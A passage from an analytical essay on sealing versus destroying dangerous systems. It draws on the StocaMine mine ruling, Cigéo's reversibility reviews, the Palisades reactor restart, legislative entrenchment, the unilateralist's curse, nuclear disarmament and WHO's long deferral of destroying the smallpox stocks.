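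The claimants' broadest argument was that permanent storage would take away later generations' freedom of choice. France's Constitutional Council had ruled in October 2023 that lawmakers must preserve that freedom when adopting measures that could cause serious and lasting environmental harm. The judges accepted that the project was irreversible by design. Workers would build twelve concrete barriers and fill the shafts, and leaving a way in would substantially weaken the seals. But since removal was no longer feasible, the judges concluded that sealing the waste was now the best way to protect the groundwater, and with it later generations' ability to meet their needs.

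The harm is uncertain, but limited according to the official modelling. Polluted brine might reach the aquifer in about a thousand years. In the worst case, mercury would exceed the drinking-water limit over an area about 105 metres long and 50 metres wide. The judges acknowledged that nobody knows exactly when the mine will flood or precisely what the waste contains.

If removal is impossible, the court's reasoning is hard to fault, since there is no point in weakening a seal to preserve a choice that nobody can make. It is more troubling that the ruling could encourage neglect. Poor maintenance may have helped make removal impossible, and that impossibility then justified ending the duty to keep removal possible. A controller that finds such a duty expensive could learn to escape it by neglecting maintenance. The state is also MDPA's only shareholder, so it granted the permit to a company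 it owned. The court held that this did not in itself prove bias.

StocaMine never went past the equivalent of the second stage of the R-scale, and its waste was in open blocks that crews could reach through tunnels. The waste still became irretrievable, and it lacked the barriers that would have made it safer if it were forgotten.

The claimants appealed, and three appeals were pending in Nancy in November 2025 (MDPA, 2025), but the work has gone ahead. In July 2026, crews were preparing barriers and backfilling tunnels, according to the state's regional environment office (DREAL Grand Est, 2026). That work is scheduled to run into 2027, and the shafts will be filled afterwards. If an appeal succeeded after that, the permit would be annulled, but the seal would already be in place.

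### Cigéo and its reviews

France has a separate law on radioactive waste that covers reversibility in much more detail. The national waste agency, Andra, intends to bury highly radioactive waste about 500 metres underground at Cigéo, a planned repository near Bure in eastern France. According to nuclear-news' *Cigéo* (2026), the volume is 83,000 cubic metres and the site is expected to open partially by 2050.

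A 2016 law defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reassess earlier choices and change course. This includes recovering packages already underground, but only in ways and for a period consistent with the plan for operating and closing the site. The repository must stay reversible for at least a hundred years, with reviews of how the principle is working at least every five years. The European Collectivity of Alsace had asked the Strasbourg court to impose the same hundred-year minimum on StocaMine if it did not annul the permit, but by then the mine was in no condition to meet it.

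Cigéo does not yet have its construction permit. A public inquiry ran from 18 May to 16 July 2026 and drew 1,528 contributions in favour and 1,548 against, according to La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo*. The inquiry commission gave a favourable opinion with two reservations. It wants Parliament to receive the reversibility reviews every five years, and the pilot phase to be limited to 6,000 packages and a smaller underground area. The government still has to submit a draft decree to the nuclear safety authority and then to the Conseil d'État, probably before the 2027 presidential election.

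One criticism of the reviews is that they do nothing to stop the physical decline. There could be twenty reviews in a hundred years, and retrieval could be a little harder at each one without anyone having broken the law. StocaMine had plenty of expert attention. An independent review in 2016 produced four reports, and further studies followed in 2018, 2020 and 2023. By 2023, the plans in the earlier studies had expired.

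Cigéo has some advantages over StocaMine. Its host rock is clay, so the speed at which the salt closed in at StocaMine is a poor guide to how long Cigéo's tunnels will last. Limiting the pilot phase also limits how much waste would have to be retrieved if the early results were bad. And the project comes up for review every five years in Parliament, which can fund repairs or order a retrieval. For the reviews to help, each one has to report how long a full retrieval would take and how long the tunnels will remain safe. If the tunnels will stay safe for less than five years longer than a retrieval would take, the next review may come too late.

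### What a controller has to fund and test

Keeping a store reversible costs far more than locking it. At StocaMine, even the structure at the top of the other shaft, Else, needed rebuilding. Engineers put up a new outer frame on new foundations because they could not predict how much work piecemeal repairs would involve or how long these would close the mine (DREAL Grand Est, 2024). Budgets for such sites are also unreliable. In *Les mines de potasse d'Alsace (MDPA) et le devenir du site Stocamine*, the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, found that winding up MDPA would cost €226 million more than it had foreseen in 2014.

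A controller needs money for the retrieval itself as well as for the repairs that keep the tunnels open. To have €456 million ready in thirty years, it would need to set aside about €252 million today, assuming the money earned 2 per cent a year above inflation. It would also need a reserve for sealing the site properly if nobody wanted the contents back. This money has to be out of reach of the controller's creditors and of later governments looking for savings, because it is meant to remain available through events such as bankruptcy or a change of priorities.

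The controller also has to test whether retrieval works. A crew should bring out some of the contents, including packages from the places that are hardest to reach, and compare what they find with the records. The removal at StocaMine from 2014 to 2017 was in effect a large test of this kind. It showed that retrieval was possible then and in those blocks, but the court was right not to treat it as proof that the remaining waste could be retrieved several years later. Test results go out of date as the site decays, so the controller has to repeat the test and use each result to recalculate the last safe date for starting retrieval.

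Some contents are too dangerous to unseal for a test. Opening a virus store, for example, creates the risk that the seal is there to prevent. The controller can still test the doors, machinery and crew with harmless substitutes, but this doesn't reveal the condition of the real contents.

Finally, someone must be obliged to act on the results. A workable rule would require a decision once the time left is less than the time needed for retrieval plus a fixed margin, say five years. The controller would then have to begin retrieval, pay for repairs that restore the margin, or seal the site permanently while it still has the shafts and crew to do it properly. Under such a rule, StocaMine's owners would have had to choose by about 2014, the year the partial removal began.

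## Why a successor may reopen what was closed

StocaMine decayed until nobody could reverse the decision to leave its waste underground. If a closed system stays in better condition, each later controller can choose whether to keep it closed, and that choice can change quickly. The company that took over the closed Palisades nuclear power plant in Michigan to dismantle it is now close to restarting its reactor.

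### Palisades and the plants that cannot come back

Entergy shut down the 805-megawatt Palisades reactor in May 2022, although its licence ran until 2031. Holtec International took over the licence that month to decommission the plant, and workers removed the fuel within weeks. Shortly afterwards, Holtec announced that it planned to restart the reactor instead, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

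The plan looked unlikely to succeed. The Manhattan Institute's *Back from the Dead*, a 2022 brief in favour of reopening closed reactors, reported that Holtec still needed state money, a buyer for the power, overdue repairs and about 400 qualified staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had no procedure for returning a retired reactor to service. It had rejected a citizen's petition for one because the industry had shown little interest.

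The plant's political and financial prospects then improved. The Biden administration pushed for a restart, the Trump administration continued to do so, and the Department of Energy offered up to $1.52 billion in loan guarantees (WVPE, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*, 2026). Two rural power cooperatives agreed to buy all of the plant's electricity (WMUK, *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor*, 2026). In July 2025 the NRC returned the plant from decommissioning to operating status. Until then, no American owner had given up a reactor's operating licence and later received another for the same plant, a point Adams had already made in *Why don't we "mothball" shutdown nuclear plants?* (2013).

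The restart is about a year late. Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026) describes cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes and a fuel assembly that tipped 30 degrees after workers placed it in the reactor. By 30 November 2026, all 204 assemblies were in place and the plant was in cold shutdown, with its cooling water at atmospheric pressure and below 93°C. Holtec still had to test the safety systems, heat the plant, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid. In October, the energy secretary said this might happen by the end of November. Holtec's contract requires it to sell power by 1 March 2027.

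Opponents doubt the plant can run safely and call the restart a waste of public money. If it does run safely, Michigan will regain a large source of electricity it would otherwise have had to replace. People who seal a system rather than destroy it hope for this kind of benefit.

Holtec also owns Indian Point in New York, where it had much less choice. By 2022, crews had cut a hatch 35 feet square in each of the two containment domes and had cut up the steam generators. The site manager told the Manhattan Institute that undoing the work would take years. By late 2024, rising demand for electricity had led owners to plan or explore restarts at Palisades, Three Mile Island and Duane Arnold. Getting nuclear power from Zion in Illinois would have required a new plant, because the old one was gone. *Tear It Down or Start It Back Up?*, in Power Magazine, reports that Zion's two reactors ran from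 1973 to 1997 and that the NRC released most of the land for unrestricted use in November 2023.

Palisades is an easy case. Entergy cited poor economics when it closed the plant, so Holtec did not have to override a warning that the reactor was too dangerous to run. By contrast, a successor that opens a store of lethal virus may be doing what the first controller feared.

### Why later controllers decide differently

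A successor can agree with every fact in its predecessor's file and still decide differently because its incentives differ. In 2013, for example, American rules encouraged owners to dismantle reactors. An operating licence cost at least $4.4 million a year in fees, compared with $231,000 for a licence only to possess the plant. Owners that chose decommissioning also gained access to money set aside for that purpose, $582 million in the case of the Vermont Yankee plant. Adams, a nuclear advocate, suspected that this fund influenced the decision to close Vermont Yankee more than the licence fee did. By contrast, the Tennessee Valley Authority kept the licences for its three Browns Ferry reactors after shutting them down in 1985, and restarted them in 1991, 1995 and 2007.

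A controller that relies on such incentives to keep a plant closed depends on rules and prices that others can change. The successor may also have different aims. For example, one government may seal a weapon because it finds the weapon immoral, and a later government may unseal it because it is losing a war.

Even the person who made a decision can later reverse it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

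The successor may also not know why the system was closed. Records of a store usually have to list its contents, but they don't have to explain why it was closed. Even the lists can be poor. An engineer told Power Magazine that a lack of historical data from older nuclear plants makes their spent fuel and waste difficult to handle. Once the reasons are lost, the case for opening looks stronger than it is, because the successor pays for guards every year and can imagine uses for the contents but can't see the accidents that the seal has prevented.

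### The value of sealing when successors make mistakes

In the earlier example, opening the sealed system had a 0.4 chance of being worth 100 and a 0.6 chance of being worth −100, upkeep cost 5, and the later choice was always correct. Now let g be the chance that a successor eventually opens the system if it is beneficial, and let e be the chance of a wrongful opening, meaning that a successor opens the system although it is harmful. Sealing is then worth

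0.4 × 100g − 0.6 × 100e − 5 = 40g − 60e − 5.

The original figure of 35 comes from setting g = 1 and e = 0. If g stays at 1, sealing is better than destruction, which is worth 0, only when e is below 0.58. This threshold is high only because the possible harm is no larger than the possible benefit. If the harm from opening a harmful system is 10,000 instead of 100, e has to be below about 0.006 for sealing to be better.

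A successor who can't tell a beneficial system from a harmful one is equally likely to open either, so g and e are equal. The formula then gives −20g − 5, which is negative however often successors open systems. In the original example, sealing is better than destruction only if g is greater than 1.5e + 0.125. For instance, if successors would open a harmful system 40 per cent of the time, they would have to open a beneficial one more than 72.5 per cent of the time.

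A stronger lock doesn't solve this problem if it stops good and bad openings equally. It multiplies g and e by the same fraction, which can shrink the expected loss but can't turn it into a gain. A lock that nobody could open would make sealing worth −5, because the controller would maintain the system and get nothing for it. A successor's freedom to open the system creates both the whole value of sealing and the risk of a wrongful opening.

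That risk accumulates over successors in the same way as a yearly chance of opening does over the years. If each of n successors independently has a chance h of wrongly opening a harmful system, then

e = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

With h at 0.05 and 20 successors, e is 0.64 and sealing is worth about −3.5, even if g is 1. A country that changes its leader every four years has 20 successors in 80 years.

The assumption that successors are independent matters a great deal, because they may all inherit the same laws, lock and fear of the contents. Suppose the first controller doesn't know how well these will work and thinks h is equally likely to be 0 for every successor or 0.10 for every successor. The average is still 0.05, but the chance that the seal survives 20 successors rises from 0.36 to 0.56. The table compares the two assumptions, with g at 1.

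| Number of successors | Worth of sealing if h is 0.05 and successors are independent | Worth of sealing if h is either 0 or 0.10 for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 5 | 21.4 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 15.5 |
| 20 | −3.5 | 8.6 |
| 50 | −20.4 | 5.2 |

On the second assumption, sealing is always better than destruction, because there is an even chance that nobody will ever wrongly open the system. If a harmful system has stayed closed through 20 successors, probably nobody will ever open it, and the chance that the next successor will is about 1 per cent.

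This is little comfort if a wrongful opening would cause a loss of 10,000. Even one successor with a 5 per cent chance of making that mistake would then be too great a risk. To keep e below 0.006 over 20 independent successors, each would need to have less than about a 1 in 3,400 chance of wrongly opening the system. It is hard to be that confident about people who haven't been born yet.

### Whether one legislature can bind the next

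American and British lawyers have traditionally held that a legislature can't bind its successors by law. Ohio had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1879 that this could not bind later legislatures. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue that courts and scholars should abandon this rule and let legislatures bind their successors within constitutional limits.

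A law might ban bicycles from a park and require a two-thirds majority to lift the ban. A later legislature could repeal the two-thirds requirement by simple majority, then lift the ban the same way. To prevent this, the drafters can also require a two-thirds majority to repeal the requirement itself. A law to keep a vault closed could do the same.

A later majority might still get around the law without repealing it. It could order the police to ignore cyclists, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". With a vault, the majority could stop paying the guards or reclassify the contents as research samples. Posner and Vermeule reply that people try to evade every kind of law, and that courts and legislatures regularly decide when an evasion amounts to a breach.

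Some critics think that a law stopping later legislatures from acting would be an unauthorised change to the constitution. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, who argue that such a law works as a constitutional restraint, which a legislature cannot create by ordinary statute. Posner and Vermeule answer that an entrenched statute differs from an amendment because it cannot expand the government's constitutional powers or remove constitutional rights, and because an amendment can overturn it.

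David Dana and Susan Koniak object that entrenchment stops a later majority from making law in the ordinary way. Posner and Vermeule reply with the example of a legislature that replaces a park's smooth paths with gravel purely to keep bicycles out. A later majority that wants cycling has to pay for new paths, and may be unwilling to. The gravel obstructs that majority just as a two-thirds rule would, yet nobody thinks the earlier legislature lacked the power to lay it. Levinson and Sachs (2015) also place formal entrenchment on a continuum with practical methods like this one, although the law condemns only the formal version.

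Destroying a system is the same kind of act as laying the gravel, but far more drastic. Under the traditional rule, a legislature can't forbid its successors to open a vault, but it can have the vault and its contents destroyed. The rule therefore protects successors from a legal barrier they might have been able to remove later, while giving a fearful legislature a reason to choose destruction. Michael Klarman, another critic, would distinguish governing the present in ways that unavoidably affect the future from trying to control the future for its own sake. By that standard, a legislature could scrap a plant to save money on guards but not simply to keep it from its successors, though in practice it could always say that it was saving money.

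A different objection is that later legislatures will know more, and entrenchment stops them from using what they have learned. Posner and Vermeule accept that this is a drawback and say it has to be weighed against the benefits of commitment in each case. It is especially serious for a sealed system, because learning more was the reason for waiting, and a law that bound successors completely would prevent them from ever reopening the system.

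Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, propose a compromise in which a legislature could require a supermajority to repeal a law only if it had passed the law by the same supermajority. They argue that this requirement would improve the quality of entrenched laws enough to compensate for their extra dangers. It would also stop a party with 51 per cent of the votes from closing a plant its opponents favour and then requiring a two-thirds vote to reopen it.

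Attempts to bind successors have had mixed results. England's Triennial Act of 1694 tried to fix parliamentary terms at three years, but Parliament overturned it 22 years later. The legislation that united England and Scotland in 1706 was also meant to bind later Parliaments, and the constitutional scholar A. V. Dicey thought that they had violated or disregarded it by the mid- to late nineteenth century. Posner and Vermeule still regard the legislation as a success, since many constitutions don't last as long.

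Officials may obey an inconvenient rule even when they can override it, and Levinson (2011) asks in *Parchment and Politics* how such arrangements become entrenched. Another law ordering officials to obey would not fully explain this, because they could override that law too. Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched laws against later legislatures. An entrenched law also would not restrain a foreign army that captured the vault.

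### When several parties can open the same system

The successors discussed so far take control one at a time. Sometimes several parties can open a system at once, for example because several governments hold samples of the same virus. Any one of them can act alone, even if a treaty forbids it, so the unilateralist's curse applies. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

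In their model, N parties each estimate the value of an action and act if the estimate is positive. All of them want what is best for everyone, and their errors are random, so they are no more likely to overestimate the value than to underestimate it. If each has a chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

This has the same form as the formula for successive controllers. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors in the parties' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One party alone would mistakenly act about 16 per cent of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent. The most optimistic member makes the decision, even though the group's average estimate may be quite accurate. If four parties in each of 20 generations could open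 a vault, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so wrongly, the vault would have less than a 2 per cent chance of staying closed.

The parties can try to prevent this by sharing their evidence and discussing it. That takes time, and they may not know who the others are. If the evidence includes instructions for making a weapon, sharing it could cause the harm they are trying to avoid. They may still disagree after a full discussion.

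Even without discussion, each party can demand stronger evidence before it acts. Auction bidders do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is likely to be whoever overestimated its value most. A party that wants to open a vault should ask what the contents are probably worth if everyone else has looked at them and thinks that opening is a mistake. In one version of the model, a lone party should act on any positive estimate, but each of two parties should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four should wait for one above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this well, since it takes difficult reasoning about probability and usually a good guess at the number of parties.

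Alternatively, the parties can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to existing laws, a vote, or even an arbitrarily chosen person. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the research. This is encouraging, although it involved only one profession and lasted less than a year.

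The sealed-system example shows how much the decision rule matters. Suppose three reviewers independently examine the system once each. Each has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a beneficial system and a 20 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful one for beneficial.

| Who can have the system opened | g | e | Worth of sealing if the harm is 100 | Worth of sealing if the harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
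| Any one of the three | 0.99 | 0.49 | 5 | −258 |
| One reviewer chosen in advance | 0.80 | 0.20 | 15 | −93 |
| Any two of the three | 0.90 | 0.10 | 25 | −32 |
| Only all three together | 0.51 | 0.01 | 15 | 11 |

Majority voting is best when the harm is 100. When the harm is 1,000, only unanimity makes sealing better than destruction. Unlike a stronger lock, these voting rules can help because they stop more bad openings than good ones. But unanimity also keeps a beneficial system closed about half the time, because the most pessimistic reviewer decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, citing the United Nations Security Council veto as an example.

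Bostrom and colleagues also admit that deferring to the group might have made history worse. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* discusses this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. Even if people who defied their peers did well on average, that is weak evidence for opening a vault whose contents could do a hundred times more harm than good.

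Most of these remedies are harder to use across generations. Today's controllers can't hold a vote with people who will inherit the vault in a century, and can only leave them laws, customs and evidence. Even among the living, it is unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting the vote to those able to act may exclude people who thought the action was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. If only governments that still held a virus could vote on opening the stores, a government that had destroyed its own samples out of caution would have no say.

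## What destruction removes and what it leaves behind

A controller that doesn't trust its successors with a sealed system can destroy it. In the worked example, destruction has a worth of 0, which assumes that nobody later rebuilds the system and does harm with it. Rebuilding it takes materials, knowledge and the will to use them, and destroying the system may leave all three in place. A government that takes its warheads apart may still have the plutonium, the designers and the enemy that made it want warheads.

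What destruction leaves behind can last for decades. South Africa destroyed its stocks of smallpox virus in 1983, according to The World Today's *Smallpox* (2011). But the World Health Organization's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that cloned fragments of the virus's DNA stayed in storage there until January 2014, when a team destroyed them in front of witnesses.

Materials, knowledge and the will to rebuild disappear in different ways. Plutonium stays usable for a very long time unless someone disposes of it. Written designs are hard to destroy completely because they are easy to copy, but practical skill is lost as people retire. The will to rebuild is the least predictable of the three, since a war or an election can bring it back within weeks.

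Destroying a system delays its successor by however long it takes to replace what is missing. The delay may be short at first and grow as the engineers leave. Restarting a sealed plant whose engineers have all retired may therefore take longer than rebuilding a small plant demolished last year, if the demolished plant's owners still have their engineers and suppliers.

### How much a state has to give up to disarm

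In 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that the principle of irreversibility should apply to nuclear disarmament. Ritchie (2023) notes in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that there has been little detailed thinking about what this means. He starts from a 2011 study by David Cliff, Hassan Elbahtimy and Andreas Persbo, who placed forms of disarmament on a scale by how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. At the low end, a state takes apart its nuclear explosives but keeps everything else, including the warhead components. At the high end, it gives up its weapons and every means of producing them.

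Disarmament proposals and treaties differ in how much they require states to destroy. A model convention that Malaysia and Costa Rica submitted to the United Nations in 2007 defined disarmament mainly as dismantling warheads and disabling their components. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons goes much further, requiring a nuclear-armed state that joins to eliminate its whole weapons programme and either eliminate the related facilities or convert them irreversibly to other uses.

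A long rebuilding time is valuable partly because it gives other countries warning. Suppose they would need a year to notice that a state was rearming. If the state could reassemble its warheads from stored parts in three months, they would find out too late. If it first had to spend ten years building new plants, they would have nine years to respond. They might also notice sooner, because a large construction site is harder to hide than work inside an existing building.

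Ritchie accepts that no process can guarantee irreversibility. A state that is determined to have nuclear weapons again, whatever the time and cost, will probably be able to build them. He therefore distinguishes total irreversibility from adequate irreversibility. One test of adequacy is whether rebuilding would take longer than other countries need to respond. A two-year delay may be enough if they can agree on a response within months, but it is of little use if they would argue for three years.

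Ritchie also distinguishes a state's capacity to rearm from its intent. He describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. To maintain this network, governments have to keep paying for it, and its managers have to train recruits, write manuals and refurbish the weapons. If they stop, the network gradually deteriorates and becomes steadily harder to rebuild. A disarming state can therefore lose much of its capacity without destroying every object, as long as it stops maintaining the rest.

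Ritchie uses the American weapons complex after the Cold War to show how a country might lose its nuclear weapons skills after disarming. He calls the analysis necessarily speculative, because no established nuclear-armed state has disarmed. South Africa comes closest. The American complex shrank while the government still wanted nuclear weapons, so its history is better evidence of how skills are lost than of whether a disarmed government would change its mind about nuclear weapons.

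The University of York project that Ritchie led assumed that deeper and wider disarmament is harder to reverse. A state with civil nuclear power or submarine reactors can rearm more easily than one without them, so Ritchie extends the scale to include limiting or even eliminating civil reactors and fuel plants. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and many governments want that energy to replace fossil fuels. Making disarmament harder to reverse can therefore also remove options that nobody meant to give up.

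A state can also take an irreversible step without disarming. By 1996 France had stopped producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. It then dismantled its production plants at Marcoule and Pierrelatte, but kept its nuclear arsenal. To produce more material for warheads, it would have to build new plants or convert civil ones to military use, which would be slow, expensive and hard to conceal. Its existing warheads don't depend on such plants in the short run. The United Kingdom, quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023), drew a general distinction between irreversible steps towards disarmament and irreversibility in a world without nuclear weapons, and pointed out that one does not necessarily lead to the other.

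### The last stocks of the smallpox virus

Smallpox killed about 30 per cent of the people who caught it, and some experts estimate that it killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. South Africa, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union then said they still held the virus, variola. Britain sent its collection to the United States in 1982, and South Africa destroyed its own a year later. Since 1984 only two laboratories have had permission to keep the virus, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other in Koltsovo, Siberia.

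Most governments expected the two laboratories to destroy these stocks too. In 1990 WHO's advisers recommended doing so by the end of 1993, once scientists had sequenced the DNA of representative strains. The plan was to destroy the stocks but keep some of the information they contained. The advisers unanimously repeated their recommendation in 1994, but the decision was up to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, which has put it off ever since.

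The simplest argument for destruction is that a virus that no longer exists can't escape. The World Today counted three accidents in smallpox research laboratories since the mid-1970s, one of them fatal. An escape would also do more harm now than in 1980, because most people born since then have never had the vaccine and immunity fades in those who have. Countries in Africa and Asia fear they would suffer most. According to a campaign group's account of the talks, reported by CIDRAP News (2006), a group of 46 African countries said in 2006 that they were worried about the safety and security of the stocks.

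Supporters of retention can reply that WHO inspects the laboratories and has repeatedly found that both meet international standards. The People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* counters that inspectors keep suggesting improvements, so the laboratories cannot be free from risk. Good inspection results are reassuring about how the laboratories are run, but they can't establish that the yearly chance of an escape is one in a million rather than one in a thousand, a difference that matters a great deal with a disease this deadly.

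The main argument for keeping the smallpox virus is that the world may need better vaccines, drugs and tests if the disease returns, and that researchers need the live virus to develop some of them. Smallpox could return even if both official stocks were destroyed. WHO's survey to find out which laboratories held the virus was voluntary, so some may have kept samples, deliberately or unknowingly. In the mid-1990s the United States said it feared that somebody might use such samples as a weapon.

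In June 2014 workers at an American facility found 16 forgotten vials, decades old, that were labelled as variola, the smallpox virus, or looked as if they might contain it. Six held live virus, including one strain that scientists had not known about. After sequencing the virus, laboratory staff destroyed the vials in front of witnesses. The discovery supports the claim that destroying the official stocks would not remove every sample. It is weaker support for keeping those stocks. The possibility of hidden vials is a reason to have good drugs and vaccines, but once researchers have developed these, keeping live virus may add little.

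Experts have disagreed about whether researchers still need the live smallpox virus. In 2010 a group of independent experts found no remaining scientific or public health reason to keep it, apart from satisfying drug regulators' requirements. The group suggested that regulators and researchers find a way around those requirements. In 2018 most members of WHO's advisory committee thought that researchers didn't need the live virus to develop safer vaccines, beyond the studies already approved. The committee was divided over diagnostic tests, but most members thought that researchers still needed the virus to develop antiviral drugs.

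The committee's position has since become firmer. WHO's *根除天花* (2024), the Chinese text of a report to its Executive Board, reports the committee's view that access to the live virus remains essential and that developing more antivirals will take time. American regulators approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in 2018, and Russian regulators approved another, NIOCH-14, in 2022. But the two drugs work in similar ways, and some patients who needed long tecovirimat treatment for mpox, a related disease, developed resistant infections. A third drug, brincidofovir, may be little used because of safety concerns.

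A complaint that the standard keeps rising would be only partly fair. In 2011 the security scholar Jonathan Tucker proposed, as a compromise, that the two laboratories reduce their stocks and study the remaining samples only until two drugs were ready for emergency use. By 2022 there were two approved drugs, yet the committee wanted more. However, it had already asked in 2018 for a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, and the resistant infections gave it a good reason to insist.

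Mpox is the best evidence that keeping the smallpox virus has been useful. In the global outbreak that began in 2022, some countries used drugs and vaccines developed against smallpox. According to WHO's *Provisional Summary Record of the Eleventh Meeting* (2024), the head of its emergencies programme recalled that in 2019 people had generally considered this family of viruses no threat, and that WHO had been under pressure to cut back its work on them. Delaying destruction is valuable because it leaves room for unexpected benefits like this. But the Swiss representative asked for mpox and the destruction of the smallpox stocks to be discussed separately in future, because the two differ in countermeasures, surveillance and research. The request was reasonable, because the fact that smallpox research has helped against mpox doesn't show that future work on mpox requires live smallpox virus.

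The possibility of recreating the virus makes destroying the stocks less final, and also makes keeping them less necessary.

Some supporters of destruction also argue that if the official stocks were gone, governments could treat anyone's possession of the virus as a crime against humanity. Opponents reply that a law could ban only unauthorised possession, so the official stocks would not have to be destroyed first. A total ban would be easier to defend, because governments would find it hard to condemn others for holding a virus they held themselves. But it would not stop anyone already willing to break the law.

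### How a temporary reprieve became permanent

The Assembly has repeatedly let the two laboratories keep the virus for longer, but it has never decided that they should keep it permanently. The event that was supposed to end the delay has also changed.

| Year | What happened | What had to come before destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Advisers recommended destruction by the end of 1993 | Sequencing of representative strains |
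| 1996 | The Assembly set a date of June 1999 | A confirming vote in May 1999 |
| 1999 | The Assembly allowed three more years of research | Another look at the question in 2002 |
| 2002 | The Assembly allowed research to continue with no end date | Completion of the research |
| 2007 | The Assembly asked for a major review of the research | A discussion in 2011 |
| 2011 | The Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed, but set no date | Research results crucial to handling an outbreak |
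| 2019 | The Assembly considered up to five more years of research | Further discussion |
| 2024 | The Assembly left the stocks in place | A review in 2029 or sooner |

The 2002 decision mattered most because it tied destruction to the progress of the research, whereas earlier decisions had required ministers to return to the question by a certain year. The Assembly said that approved research had to be limited in time but did not specify the limit, and researchers can nearly always find another useful experiment. In their *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, prepared for a meeting of WHO's Executive Board in January 2012, campaigners from the People's Health Movement complained that the number of projects was rising when it should have been falling towards zero.

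Even the outcome in 2024 is unclear, because WHO's accounts differ. Its *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* says that the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus. A 2025 WHO progress report says more cautiously that member states noted the benefits of the research and that it should continue. The difference doesn't affect the laboratories, which keep the virus whether the Assembly endorses this or merely fails to stop it.

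The laboratories will keep the virus unless governments agree on a date for destroying it and then keep to that date. This default explains much of the history. When the Assembly named a month in 1996, destruction still depended on a second vote. Ten years later, the African group proposed a new deadline of June 2010. The United States and Russia generally opposed it, and the Americans offered only a major review that year. The working group could not agree on a date, although its chair said that members had met both inside and outside the room, including in front of the elevator and in the restroom.

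The risk from each delay can look small while the total grows large, as with repeated payments for upkeep. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000 each year. Five more years of storage then carry a risk of about 0.5 per cent, which a government might accept in return for a better drug. But the risk over the 49 years from 1980 to the review planned for 2029 is about 4.8 per cent.

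The Assembly could reverse the default by ordering destruction on a fixed date unless its members voted to continue. Supporters of retention would then have to win the argument again every few years. But if members couldn't agree on terms, the deadlock would lead to destruction, and they could permanently lose something most of them wanted to keep. Governments can correct a mistaken delay at the next meeting if no escape has occurred, which is a good reason for any single deferral and will be an equally good one in 2029.

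The governments that want to keep the virus would probably deny that they have drifted into doing so. At the Executive Board in January 2024, the United States said that the laboratories should destroy the stocks only once the world was prepared for an outbreak and nobody needed the virus for countermeasures. This is a real condition, but it is unclear who would judge that the world was prepared, or how much vaccine would be enough. Thailand, which wants the stocks destroyed, suggested that the countries that want to keep them should pay to make new vaccines and drugs available cheaply to developing countries. Each further delay would then cost those countries money, which might give them a reason to define when the work would be finished.

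Destroying the virus has remained physically possible after every deferral, since staff could destroy the vials quickly, as they did with those found in 2014. Whether it is politically possible depends on the two governments that hold the vials. The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, as announced in CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), and so lost its vote in the Assembly. In a US Senate (2026) letter that March, Tim Kaine and other senators asked whether the government still accepted WHO's authority over inspections of the American stockpile. WHO (2026) inspected the Atlanta laboratory from 27 April to 1 May and found nothing that needed immediate correction. The United States therefore still lets inspectors in, but that is a much smaller concession than destroying the virus on a date set by an organisation it has left.

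## How a promise to keep something closed, or intact, can be checked

A controller that seals a system usually promises not to open it, and not to destroy it or let it fall apart. Both promises are about the future. WHO's inspectors can check how the Atlanta laboratory stores its smallpox virus, for example, but not what the American government will do with it next year.

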